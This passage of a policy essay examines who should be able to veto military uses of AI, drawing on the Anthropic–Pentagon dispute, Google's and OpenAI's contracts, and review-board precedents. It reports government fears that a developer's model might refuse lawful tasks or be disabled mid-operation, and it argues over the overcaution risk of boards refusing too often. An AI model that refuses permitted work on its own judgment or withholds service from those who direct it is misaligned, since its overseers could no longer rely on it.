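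The contract is not public. Reuters repeated the main terms from The Information's report but could not verify the report. Both sides reportedly agree that, without proper human oversight and control, the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Anthropic had insisted on limits in the same two areas. But "should not" is weaker than a prohibition, and the Pentagon could argue that even mass surveillance is acceptable with enough oversight. The agreement also reportedly denies Google any veto over lawful operations. A Google spokesperson told The Information that the agreement amended an existing contract with the Pentagon.

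Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, posted that Google "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios. He seems to be right, based on the reported wording. In its defence, Google told the Washington Examiner that it supports government work in areas such as logistics, cybersecurity, translation and fleet maintenance. Many of the critics would accept those uses, but "any lawful government purpose" covers much more.

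Google's management refused one military project in 2026, withdrawing from a drone-swarm programme after an ethics review. The Pentagon does not appear to have punished the company. One plausible reason is that leaving a competition does not limit what the Pentagon may do with products it has already bought.

### The DeepMind union campaign

DeepMind staff requested union recognition a week after the report. The Communication Workers Union said that 98% backed the bid in a vote of its members at DeepMind. Recognition would cover about 1,000 people, but the staff as a whole had not voted, so the result doesn't show how many DeepMind researchers object to military work.

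On 20 May Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered to meet them through ACAS, a public mediation body. Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the unions had asked to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday". If recognition covers only those subjects, Google could grant it and still refuse to negotiate about an ethics body, a right of moral refusal or its military contracts.

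The staff would then have to rely on pressure. Their campaign included plans for "research strikes", in which employees would stop working on core products such as Gemini. This would be individual refusal on a larger scale, aimed at the product the Pentagon wants. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff had never had very direct leverage, and that it had always worked by making controversial projects too costly to continue. A strike by a few dozen people might not do that at a company of Google's size, but a strike by the people who train Gemini could.

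The ACAS talks evidently did not produce an agreement, since the unions applied for a ballot in November. Google appears to have granted none of the demands about military work by early December 2026.

### The two limits Anthropic kept

At Anthropic, management itself refused the Pentagon's terms. The company had supplied Claude to defence and intelligence agencies since 2024, under a usage policy that the Pentagon's partners had accepted. In autumn 2025 it began discussing a new deployment on the Pentagon's general AI portal, and the Pentagon told it to remove every restriction. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic agreed to drop most of them. It kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

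Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for the two bans. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to conduct lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. That is a technical judgement that the people who train and test a model are well placed to make. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things existing law was not written to address. That is partly a judgement about what the law should allow, and a developer has less claim to special authority there.

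Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The dispute was therefore mainly about who would decide how the military could use AI. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later wrote that military authority belonged to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company".

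The Pentagon also had a practical worry. Emil Michael, the under secretary who was its negotiator, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. That would reasonably alarm a commander with minutes to act. But the California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

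On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He added that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses" or be designated a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier whose products might endanger its systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because they imply that the company is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

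Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He also announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

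### The case for treating a supplier's influence as a risk

Michael set out the Pentagon's security argument in a four-page memo on 2 March. The argument was at first that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic has no technical means of doing either on a classified network, and in the California case the government stopped relying on the claim that it could.

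The argument is stronger when applied to the next model. Armed forces need new versions from the developer because they cannot keep using an old model for long while the technology improves. The developer's training shapes how each version behaves, and neither side can fully inspect the result. Anthropic openly trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and Claude has refused requests from government users. If the company also objects to some of the Pentagon's possible uses, officials cannot be sure that the next version will do what a commander asks.

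The Pentagon's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). This fear is reasonable, because a company that has refused two uses may later refuse a third, which would be a serious problem for an army that has planned around the company's model.

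Michael also cited an Anthropic executive's question to a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Media reports in the court record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use. Michael still wrote that the episode raised concerns that Anthropic might disable its software. Any ethics board would have to ask how customers use a model, so the Pentagon might treat even the board's ordinary enquiries as a warning sign.

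However, the argument applies to every developer. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, which left trust as the only difference between Anthropic and its competitors. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new version before they use it. Testing would probably catch a model that often refused military tasks, though it might miss one that refused only in rare circumstances.

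Bloomberg Government reported that Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued that the government can decline to buy a model that does not meet its needs. This seems to be the best reply, but contractors also build Claude into products they sell to the Pentagon, so the Pentagon could stop buying from Anthropic and still depend on its model. That dependence justifies some control over contractors' Pentagon work, but not a ban on all their dealings with Anthropic.

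### Two courts and two laws

The Pentagon excluded Anthropic under two laws, and different courts review exclusions under each. The older law, 10 USC 3252, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. A 2018 law on supply-chain security covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt or deny its use.

Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled on 27 August that the designation under the older law was illegal. She held that the law was aimed at covert acts, while Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given the company no chance to respond before acting. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on contractors doing other business with Anthropic.

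Lin's evidence included an email that Michael sent Amodei about the draft contract on 4 March, the day after Hegseth finalised the designation. Michael wrote, "I think we are very close here." It is hard to see why he would want a contract with a company he considered an unacceptable threat. The Pentagon's rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it instead. The Army's review board had a similar problem in 1990, when a lawyer who had represented the Pentagon in its talks with the FDA briefed members on the drug waiver.

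The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the 2018 law on 25 September, by two votes to one. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a security risk. He relied on the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude and the dispute over the overseas operation. He wrote that the company's good intentions did not matter, because the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Katsas also rejected the free speech claim, because he found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

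Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought "manipulate" had to mean something deceptive, since it appears in a list with sabotage and malicious code. On her reading, Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government disliked. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and risking designation as a national security threat. Her reading fits the statute's list of verbs better, though the majority is right that the phrase "any person" differs from the older law.

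The two rulings can coexist, because the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the older law's narrower definition. But they differ on why the Pentagon acted. If Lin is right, Anthropic might have avoided punishment by refusing quietly. If the appeals court is right, the refusal itself was enough to bring punishment, which is worse for a researcher veto because its purpose is to refuse certain uses.

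Neither ruling would require the Pentagon to accept a developer's limits. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". The courts disagreed only about whether the government could do more than switch to another vendor.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing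 in mid-November, and the court appears not to have ruled on the request by early December.

### What the refusal cost Anthropic

Anthropic's two-year agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million, but the company feared much larger losses from its other customers. It told the California court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work for the FDA, a non-defence agency.

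Anthropic made these forecasts while seeking an injunction, so it had reason to emphasise the damage. The government pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen and that the company was still speaking freely. Lin answered that her preliminary injunction of 26 March had held off the harm. She may be right, but because of the injunction nobody knows how much harm the full measures would have done.

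The appeals court gave less weight to the financial harm, and on 8 April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while the case continued. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the Pentagon's supply of AI during a war. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A cautious contractor might well stop using them even for work the designation does not cover.

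Parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's technology. In April the company briefed officials on Mythos, a new model it was deploying for defensive cybersecurity, and Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on it. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos by then, according to news reports in the court record. A developer whose model is clearly better than its competitors' can evidently refuse some terms and still keep some government customers.

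Under the Common Rule, a university risks losing federal money if it ignores its IRB's refusal. Anthropic, by contrast, lost federal business because its managers would not withdraw their own refusal. Each time an AI company's ethics board refused a Pentagon use, it would be asking managers to accept that kind of loss, and Google's managers have shown little sign that they would.

### OpenAI's agreement

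OpenAI announced its own classified agreement within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. It accepted lawful use as the general standard but says it kept "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, according to Axios. Google reportedly agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, so OpenAI seems to have got better terms. OpenAI also rejected the Pentagon's proposed wording about "minimal refusal rates" without losing the contract, which shows that a developer can refuse some terms during negotiations.

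Amodei told Anthropic's staff in an internal memo that the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement were "safety theater". His company had just lost the business to OpenAI, so he was not a neutral judge. But OpenAI has not published enough of the contract for outsiders to tell whether it could still use its discretion in a serious disagreement. If OpenAI blocked a use that the Pentagon considered lawful, the Pentagon could argue that the company had broken the contract.

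The agreement also makes the government's security argument harder to accept. OpenAI says it controls the classifiers on its models, while Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts. On those accounts, OpenAI has more power to interfere with a live military system than Anthropic had. The Pentagon could reply that OpenAI has agreed to all lawful uses and so has no declared reason to interfere. That is a fair answer, but it means the Pentagon will tolerate a supplier's technical influence as long as the supplier does not say it will use that influence to refuse a lawful operation.

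A group of OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court. In the California case, 38 people working at major AI companies argued in a brief that the government's measures against Anthropic would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. The briefs gave these employees no say over their own employers' contracts.

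### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

The military kept access to Claude for a time after the refusal. Hegseth required Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months, and Amodei had offered an orderly transition, so Anthropic was not trying to withdraw the model at once. The war in Iran began the day after Hegseth announced the ban, and the Pentagon at first used Claude in the war even though it had called Anthropic untrustworthy.

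By early May the Pentagon had agreements with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection, according to DW. Not all of these companies make models that compete directly with Claude, and connecting a new model to classified systems takes time, so some units probably had to use a less suitable tool for a while. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon gave up a military task because Anthropic had refused.

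The next company to refuse will probably have less leverage than Anthropic had, because the Pentagon now has several suppliers. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that avoiding dependence on a single vendor was a priority, according to Tom's Hardware. The Pentagon would find it much harder to replace several developers that refused together, but OpenAI, Google and xAI have each accepted terms that Anthropic refused.

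## Forms a binding refusal could take in an AI company

Anthropic's refusal and Google's 2018 pledge both depended on the companies' managers, who stood by the first and dropped the second. For a refusal to survive a change of mind, a company would have to give the power to refuse to someone other than its managers, or write the refusal into a rule they cannot easily change. Four existing arrangements come close: a legal right for individuals to refuse work, an outside ethics board, a review that researchers must complete before they receive funding, and a university rule against military research.

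### A right for each engineer

The conscience clause that Congress passed in 1974 is still law, as 42 USC 300a-7(d). According to the text on govinfo, the US government's publishing site, anyone can refuse, for religious or moral reasons, to work on research that the health department funds. The heading in HHS's *Church Amendments, 42 U.S.C. § 300a-7* is "Sterilization or abortion", but this subsection is not limited to those procedures, so a laboratory technician could use it to refuse work on a virus.

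The law gives more people the right to refuse than it protects from punishment for refusing. Its ban on employers discriminating against those who refuse applies to "any physician or other health care personnel". A hospital's statistician can therefore refuse to work on a study but may not be protected from being denied a promotion for it. An AI company that copied the law would need to protect everyone who has the right to refuse.

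Suppose the company that supplies the military headquarters described earlier asks an engineer to fine-tune its model on past target lists. Under a similar clause, she could refuse and keep her job. The company would move her to the version trained on supply reports and give the target lists to a colleague. The clause would spare her from work she thinks is wrong, but the planning team would still get its model.

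Reassignment is harder when an engineer works on the general model. If she improves how the model reads images, she also improves its target proposals, though she may never see a military contract. She could refuse under a broad reading of "assist", and so could almost everyone else who trains the model. Management would surely insist on a narrow reading that covered only people assigned to the contract. DeepMind staff who want a "right of moral refusal" would have to specify in its wording which reading applies.

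Individual refusal has the most effect where replacements are scarce. Few engineers have the security clearances needed to work at a classified site, so three or four refusals there might delay a deployment by months. The company could avoid later delays by asking engineers about their objections before sponsoring them for a clearance, unless the clause also prohibited such questions.

### Axon's ethics board

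Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board of 12 experts in fields such as technology, policing and privacy. It had some successes, such as persuading Axon not to put face recognition on its body cameras. In early June 2022, soon after mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, Axon announced that it would develop drones armed with Tasers. According to Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the company planned to station the drones in advance at places where shootings might happen and surround those places with cameras streaming live video.

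Axon had committed to consulting its ethics board. Barry Friedman, then the board's chair, said he "begged" the chief executive, Rick Smith, not to announce the plan for Taser-armed drones without consulting it first, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). Smith went ahead, and nine of the 12 members resigned within a week. They wrote that they had always known they were "advisory only" and had seen Axon reject their advice before.

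Axon halted its Taser drone project as nine members of its ethics board resigned, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). The resignations achieved what the members' advice had not, at least for a time. But the members could resign only once. By September 2023 Axon had bought a company that makes military drones, and the nine were no longer on the board to object.

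The duty to consult failed because Smith could ignore it without consequence. He could announce a product without the board's signature, whereas a university cannot start a federally funded study without certifying its IRB's approval. An advisory board can still influence undecided managers, as may have happened in Google's internal review of the drone-swarm challenge, but it is a poor safeguard when the chief executive is in a hurry.

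### Stanford's review before funding

Stanford University tried making ethics review a condition of research funding. It set up its Ethics and Society Review (ESR) in 2020 because most AI research fell outside its IRB's remit. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the process and its first year.

Stanford's institute for AI research, HAI, does not release money for a project until a review of the project's risks to society is complete. HAI first chooses the projects it would like to fund. At least two faculty members then read each applicant's short statement on those risks and what the research team will do about them. One reviewer comes from a related field and one has a different perspective, and each rates their concern from one to five. The panel sends its first comments without the reviewers' names, to avoid damaging relations between colleagues. If the panel is worried,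 the researchers must respond, sometimes more than once.

In its first year the ESR reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a response from all six of the large projects and ten of the 35 small ones, and it eventually supported all 41. Researchers from 23 of the small projects answered a survey. All were willing to go through the review again, and 58% felt it had influenced their project's design. *Ethics and society review*, the published version, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for the 58% figure, which is wide because so few people answered. Some researchers had applied to the programme because of the review, so the respondents may have been unusually favourable towards it.

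In one project the panel reviewed, researchers wanted to build AI models that interpret satellite images for sustainability work. They warned that military and intelligence organisations in authoritarian states could use the models for mass surveillance, but argued that such states could already build their own. They promised to work only on sustainability. The panel commented that their answer relied on an assumption about what malicious users would find attractive, and that naming a misuse does not prevent it. It suggested further safeguards but did not require a reply. Neither side seems to have discussed use by the American military.

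The review is compulsory, unlike review by Axon's board, but the panel's verdict is only advisory and HAI makes the final decision. Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, the instructions for applicants, says that any unresolved disagreement goes to HAI's executive leadership and describes the ESR as "a coach, not a reviewer".

The ESR has lasted, and by November 2024 it had reviewed more than 160 proposals for over $67 million of research (Stanford HAI, 2024). Applicants for HAI's 2026 grants still had to submit a statement, and Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* lists the panel's recommendation as one of seven selection criteria. These grants are worth at most $75,000 each, so the experiment provides little evidence of how a panel would fare against a $200 million contract.

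An AI company could require the board's approval for something other than a grant. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies might make permission to hire depend on it. For military work, it would be better to require approval before the model's weights are copied to a classified network. If the transfer needed a digital key held by the board, managers could not simply forget to consult it. The board would lose most of this leverage once the weights were copied, so it would have to set its conditions beforehand.

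### German civil clauses

A binding refusal could take the form of a fixed rule, which needs no panel. A German university with a civil clause, or *Zivilklausel*, commits itself to research for civilian purposes only. The University of Bremen adopted the first in 1986, and about 70 universities and colleges now have one, according to an article in Ossietzky (2024) that criticizes Bavaria's attempt to ban such clauses.

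On 23 July 2024, Bavaria passed a law that prohibits universities from adopting civil clauses and permits the military use of research results. No Bavarian university had a civil clause at the time. The law also directs universities to cooperate with the German armed forces, the Bundeswehr, and makes cooperation compulsory if the state's science ministry finds, at the Bundeswehr's request, that national security requires it.

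About 200 plaintiffs challenged a Bavarian law that required universities to cooperate with the Bundeswehr, according to the education union GEW's *Verfassungsgericht stoppt Zwang zur Bundeswehr Kooperation an Hochschulen* (2026). On 3 March 2026, Bavaria's constitutional court ruled partly in their favour. It struck down the compulsory cooperation because only the federal parliament may legislate on defence, according to the court's *Pressemitteilung zur Entscheidung des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs vom 3. März 2026* (2026). That reasoning would not stop the federal parliament from passing a similar rule, though other constitutional objections might.

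The court left the ban on civil clauses in place because the plaintiffs had not shown how it could violate their fundamental rights. In its view, the ban increases the freedom of individual scientists, because a university can no longer stop someone who owns the rights to an invention from offering it to the military. The ban does not let the armed forces take results without permission. A university might argue that the ban interferes with its right to govern itself, but the court did not decide that point because no university or faculty was among the plaintiffs.

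The court's argument about individual freedom matters less in an AI company, where the employer normally owns the model. A company that adopted a civil clause would be limiting its use of its own property. But its managers could repeal the clause, as Google's managers did with a narrower pledge, and a government could legislate against such clauses, as Bavaria did.

A strict civil clause would also prohibit the fuel summaries that many critics of AI targeting would accept. But because it makes no exceptions, staff can easily tell whether a contract with an army breaks it. A rule against "harmful" military uses would need somebody to interpret it, so the company would again have to choose a board.

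### Proposals to review AI research

Recent proposals to extend biomedical review to AI mostly concern research and misuse, not sales to armed forces. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2024) proposes that reviewers apply the framework for dual use research of concern (DURC) to language models, with criteria rewritten for the purpose. US DURC policy worked through conditions on federal funding. A government that copied this method could bind a university laboratory but not a company training a model with its own money. It would also adopt the framework's idea of misuse, which does not normally include lawful use by the country's own armed forces.

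In a 2024 letter, the scholars behind Stanford's review suggested a milder change for the National Science Foundation, which funds much American computer science. The foundation would ask applicants about possible harms to society and add reviewers to judge the answers. A bad assessment could lead the foundation to deny a grant, but no reviewer would have a veto. Motivated misuse, or deliberate use for harm, had come up in 61% of the HAI projects the scholars reviewed. Their examples include insurers denying claims and criminals designing toxic chemicals, but none involves an army.

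Companies can also widen their own research reviews. Microsoft Research has had an ethics programme since 2013 that considers effects on communities as well as on the people studied. But a research review might not cover a contract to supply a finished model.

The White House accord of September 2026 goes further into companies' operations. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes how Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI agreed to four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to assess the controls, and have an independent committee of directors ensure that problems are fixed.

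On 3 December the six companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. They also aim to have the directors' committees meet by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the commitments are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish their work.

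Under the published terms, an auditor cannot stop a project. The directors' committee is more powerful because a company's directors can usually halt its work, but their role under the accord is to fix failures in safety controls. The accord covers models that help people make weapons or break into computer systems without permission. If a planning team asked for targets and the model supplied them, the controls would have worked as intended.

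The accord's supervisors also make it an unlikely route to a veto over military uses. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic and wrote the memo calling the company a security risk, is a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the deadlines. President Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). A board created by the president would have trouble refusing a use that he had ordered as commander-in-chief.

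### What a binding board would need

None of these arrangements has all the features a board would need to hold a real veto over military uses. An AI company could provide some of these features on its own, but others depend on the Pentagon or Congress.

The board's charter should be in the company's founding documents, so that managers cannot change it without a shareholder vote. This protects the board less at a company whose founders control most of the votes. The charter should require the board to review every military contract, renewal and amendment, every model version fine-tuned for a military customer, and every installation on a classified network, whether the company sells directly or through a contractor. It must also let the board refuse because of what the customer will do with the model, which an IRB cannot do. Approval should require a majority of the members present, as it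 does on an IRB.

The charter binds only the company, so the customer must also sign a contract that recognises the board's decisions. The headquarters' contract could permit fuel summaries but exclude proposing, ranking or selecting targets. It could also let a cleared inspector read the logs and let the company suspend service if the board found a breach. If the planning team asked for targets, the Pentagon, rather than the company, would be breaking the contract.

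At present the Pentagon would probably refuse to sign, because it wants "any lawful use" wording in all its AI contracts. The board could still stop the company from signing on those terms, but it would have no say in how the Pentagon used a model it already had.

Members of the review board need secure tenure because they may have to turn down the company's largest customer. They could serve a single fixed term, with pay set in advance and removal only for serious misconduct. Someone other than the chief executive should choose most of them. If the veto is to belong to researchers, the company's researchers could elect some members, who would know the model's weaknesses. Other members could come from outside the company, since their careers would depend less on it.

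Some members would need security clearances. The government, which would also be the customer, decides who gets one, so it could keep a sceptical member off classified cases by delaying or denying a clearance. The charter could discourage this by barring approval of any classified project while a seat requiring a clearance was vacant. The Pentagon would then have a reason to process applications quickly, though it could still favour members it expected to agree with it.

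Managers should be able to appeal, because a board can misunderstand a project. HHS lets an institution take an IRB's refusal to another IRB, and an AI company could set up a second panel with equally secure members. An appeal to the chief executive would make the review advisory. A cleared member who lost a vote could also have a right to appeal, as under the Energy Department's rules.

Protection from retaliation has to cover the company as well as its staff. The company can promise not to punish board members or any employee who reports an undisclosed military use, but it cannot stop the Pentagon from treating the board's refusal as evidence of a supply-chain risk. After the appeals court's September ruling against Anthropic, protection for the company would probably have to come from Congress, perhaps through a law that bars agencies from blacklisting a supplier for limits it has openly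 stated. Without that protection, shareholders might reasonably ask why the company should keep a board that could cost it billions of dollars.

### Three ways round the board

Even if a company has all of this and the Pentagon has signed the contract, the headquarters could still try to avoid the board by relabelling what it does. If the contract excludes "targeting", the planning team could ask for "priority locations" instead. A clause that describes the function, such as one covering any output the user intends to use in choosing what to attack, would be harder to evade. The contract also has an advantage over the Common Rule, because it would apply even if the Pentagon classified the activity as an operation rather than research.

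But the jobs overlap, because the model's ranking of the analyst's overnight leads affects what the planners see. Banning this ranking would rule out a great deal of ordinary intelligence work, but allowing it would let the model indirectly influence the choice of targets. The board could allow ranking on condition that officers did not pass the results straight to the planners. An inspector reading the logs might catch a breach, but probably not until after the strike had taken place.

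The company's managers could also relabel a project to avoid the veto. Google described its classified agreement as an amendment to an existing contract, so the charter should cover amendments. A charter limited to "weapons" would not cover a planning tool that contains no weapon.

A board can deal with secrecy more easily before a model is installed than afterwards. If it cannot see the purpose of a project, it can refuse approval, and the company keeps the weights. Once the model is on the classified network, the board depends on its cleared members and the logs it receives. If the headquarters moved the target work to a system the inspector did not know about, the board might never find out. Even if the board did find out, the company might only be able to respond by withholding updates and engineers.

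The board would have the least effect on a customer that changed supplier, because its charter binds only one company. The Pentagon could turn to competitors, as it did after Anthropic's refusal, and those competitors might have more permissive boards or none.

Developers could try to close this route by adopting the same rule together. The six signatories of the accord have already agreed to meet regularly about safety standards. However, an agreement among competitors to refuse a customer might break antitrust law, and any developer that stayed out would gain the business. Open-weight models would also remain available. Congress could require review of every military deployment, which would cover the Pentagon's own engineers as well as the companies.

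## Who should have the last word on a military use

An AI company could give a board a veto over military uses, but it is a separate question whether it should. The biomedical boards suggest an argument that it should:

1. Society lets reviewers whom nobody elected stop research that endangers people who cannot protect themselves.
2. Military uses of AI endanger people who cannot protect themselves.
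3. The people who build an AI model understand its failures best.
4. Therefore the people who build a model should be able to stop its military use.

All three premises are partly true. Together they support giving somebody a veto and giving the builders a hearing, but the conclusion goes further than that. Under the IRB system, knowing the most about a study does not entitle someone to vote on it. The researcher in the invented sleep study had no vote, even though she knew far more about her drug than the retired schoolteacher on the board, who had one.

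### Whether review boards deserve their own power

American review boards have a public mandate, even though voters do not choose their members. Congress passed the 1974 Act that required the boards, government departments wrote the detailed rules, and either Congress or the departments could reduce the boards' powers. An ethics board that an AI company set up by itself would have no such mandate.

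Some scholars think IRBs have too much power even with a mandate. The historian Zachary Schrag argued in *Ethical Imperialism* (2010) that officials wrote the rules with medical experiments in mind and then imposed them on interviews and surveys, with little evidence that social scientists were harming anyone. Carl Schneider, a law professor, went further in *The Censor's Hand* (2015), arguing that the whole system does more harm than good because boards delay and distort useful research and are barely accountable for it. Critics often cite a project in Michigan intensive care units that used a checklist to reduce bloodstream infections. In 2007 federal officials decided that the project had needed more ethics review than it received, and they dropped their objection only after a public outcry.

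Defenders of the boards reply that nobody can count the injuries a board has prevented. Two of the three boards GAO tested rejected its dangerous fake device. Robert Klitzman, whose interviews with board members turned up many conflicts of interest, argued in *The Ethics Police?* (2015) for reforming the boards and making them more open rather than abolishing them.

Schneider's criticism would also apply to an AI company's board. The public blames a review board for a study that hurts a volunteer, but hardly anyone notices the patients who died waiting for a treatment because the board delayed a trial. A board that reviewed military AI could expect blame for a strike on a school, but little or none for soldiers who died without a tool it had refused. It would therefore have a reason to refuse too often.

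### People who cannot say no

A woman who lives beside a truck park cannot protect herself from a strike if a model puts the park on a target list. Enemy soldiers, by contrast, can shoot back, and the law of war permits attacks on them. Military AI might even protect the woman if it helps officers tell her house from the trucks. The premise that the people affected cannot protect themselves is therefore true of some uses, especially targeting, but refusing such a use could also endanger civilians.

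An IRB's authority is closely tied to consent. A volunteer in the sleep study could refuse to join or leave after a bad first night, and much of the board's work is making sure volunteers know this. The woman beside the truck park has no such choice for a reviewer to protect, so one could conclude that IRBs are no precedent for her case. An IRB's criteria would also be useless in war, because no board could find that an air strike minimised the risks to its target.

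But biomedical rules often become stricter when people cannot choose for themselves. Since 1996 the FDA has allowed some emergency trials on patients who are too ill to consent. Researchers must first consult the community where the trial will run, and the trial must offer the patients themselves a prospect of benefit. By the same reasoning, the woman's inability to refuse strengthens the case for having someone outside the army examine a targeting system before officers use it. It is a weaker argument for giving a veto to AI researchers, who do not represent her either. A specialist in civilian harm might serve her better than the engineer who trained the model.

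### What the builders know

Developers know a lot about how their models fail, because they choose the training data and test the results. They know much less about what happens on a classified network, as the Minab school strike showed. The Pentagon can better judge how clear its images are and whether officers at the end of a long shift still check the model's suggestions.

The builders' expertise also covers only some of the questions a veto would raise. They can answer technical questions, such as whether a model can tell an army truck from a school bus in a blurred image, but they have no more authority than any other citizen on the political and moral question of whether a war is just.

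A veto limited to reliability would be easier to defend, because the reviewers would not be overruling the government on whether to fight. Suppose the developer tests the headquarters' model on images of 500 civilian vehicles, and the model marks 40 of them as military. The reviewers refuse to release it for target proposals until it makes fewer than ten such mistakes. The Pentagon can repeat the test, the developer can retrain the model, and the refusal ends when the model passes.

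Choosing ten as the limit is only partly a technical decision, however, because it depends both on how often officers make the same mistake without the model and on how much risk to civilians is acceptable for a given military gain. Elected officials could set the limit in advance and leave the reviewers to decide only whether a model meets it. Reviewers who opposed the war might still be tempted to keep finding faults, so someone else should be able to check their results.

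This narrower veto would disappoint many of the people who want a veto, because reviewers would have to approve any model that passed the agreed test, even if they opposed the war. A more accurate model would not satisfy the DeepMind staff who asked Google to end the American and Israeli militaries' use of its AI.

### The case for elected governments

The president and Congress answer to voters for the country's defence. Voters can remove a president who starts a foolish war, Congress can refuse to pay for it, and a court martial can try an officer who commits a war crime. Nobody outside the company could remove the members of its ethics board, and those members would not have to fight the war if they were wrong. People who would welcome a board that stopped target proposals in Iran might object if a board used the same power to withdraw its model from a country resisting an invasion.

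President Trump made this view official policy on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) bases trust in the military on "an unbroken chain of command and accountability" that begins with the democratic process. It directs national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on or prevent its use. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against the policy. They can grant exceptions for up to a year. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) treats the memorandum as a response to the Anthropic dispute.

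This policy would conflict with a contract that let a developer suspend service if the headquarters asked for targets. Refusing to sign at all would be different, because troops cannot depend on a system they never received.

A refusal can also lead to deaths. If a model could spot incoming drones a few seconds sooner than a soldier can, withholding it would leave soldiers less protected without giving them a say. An adversary's engineers may have no veto, and then only the countries that allowed one would fall behind. The trial judge in *Doe v. Sullivan* thought that even a court should not review a military decision of this kind, and a company's board has a weaker claim to do so than a court.

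### Replies to the case

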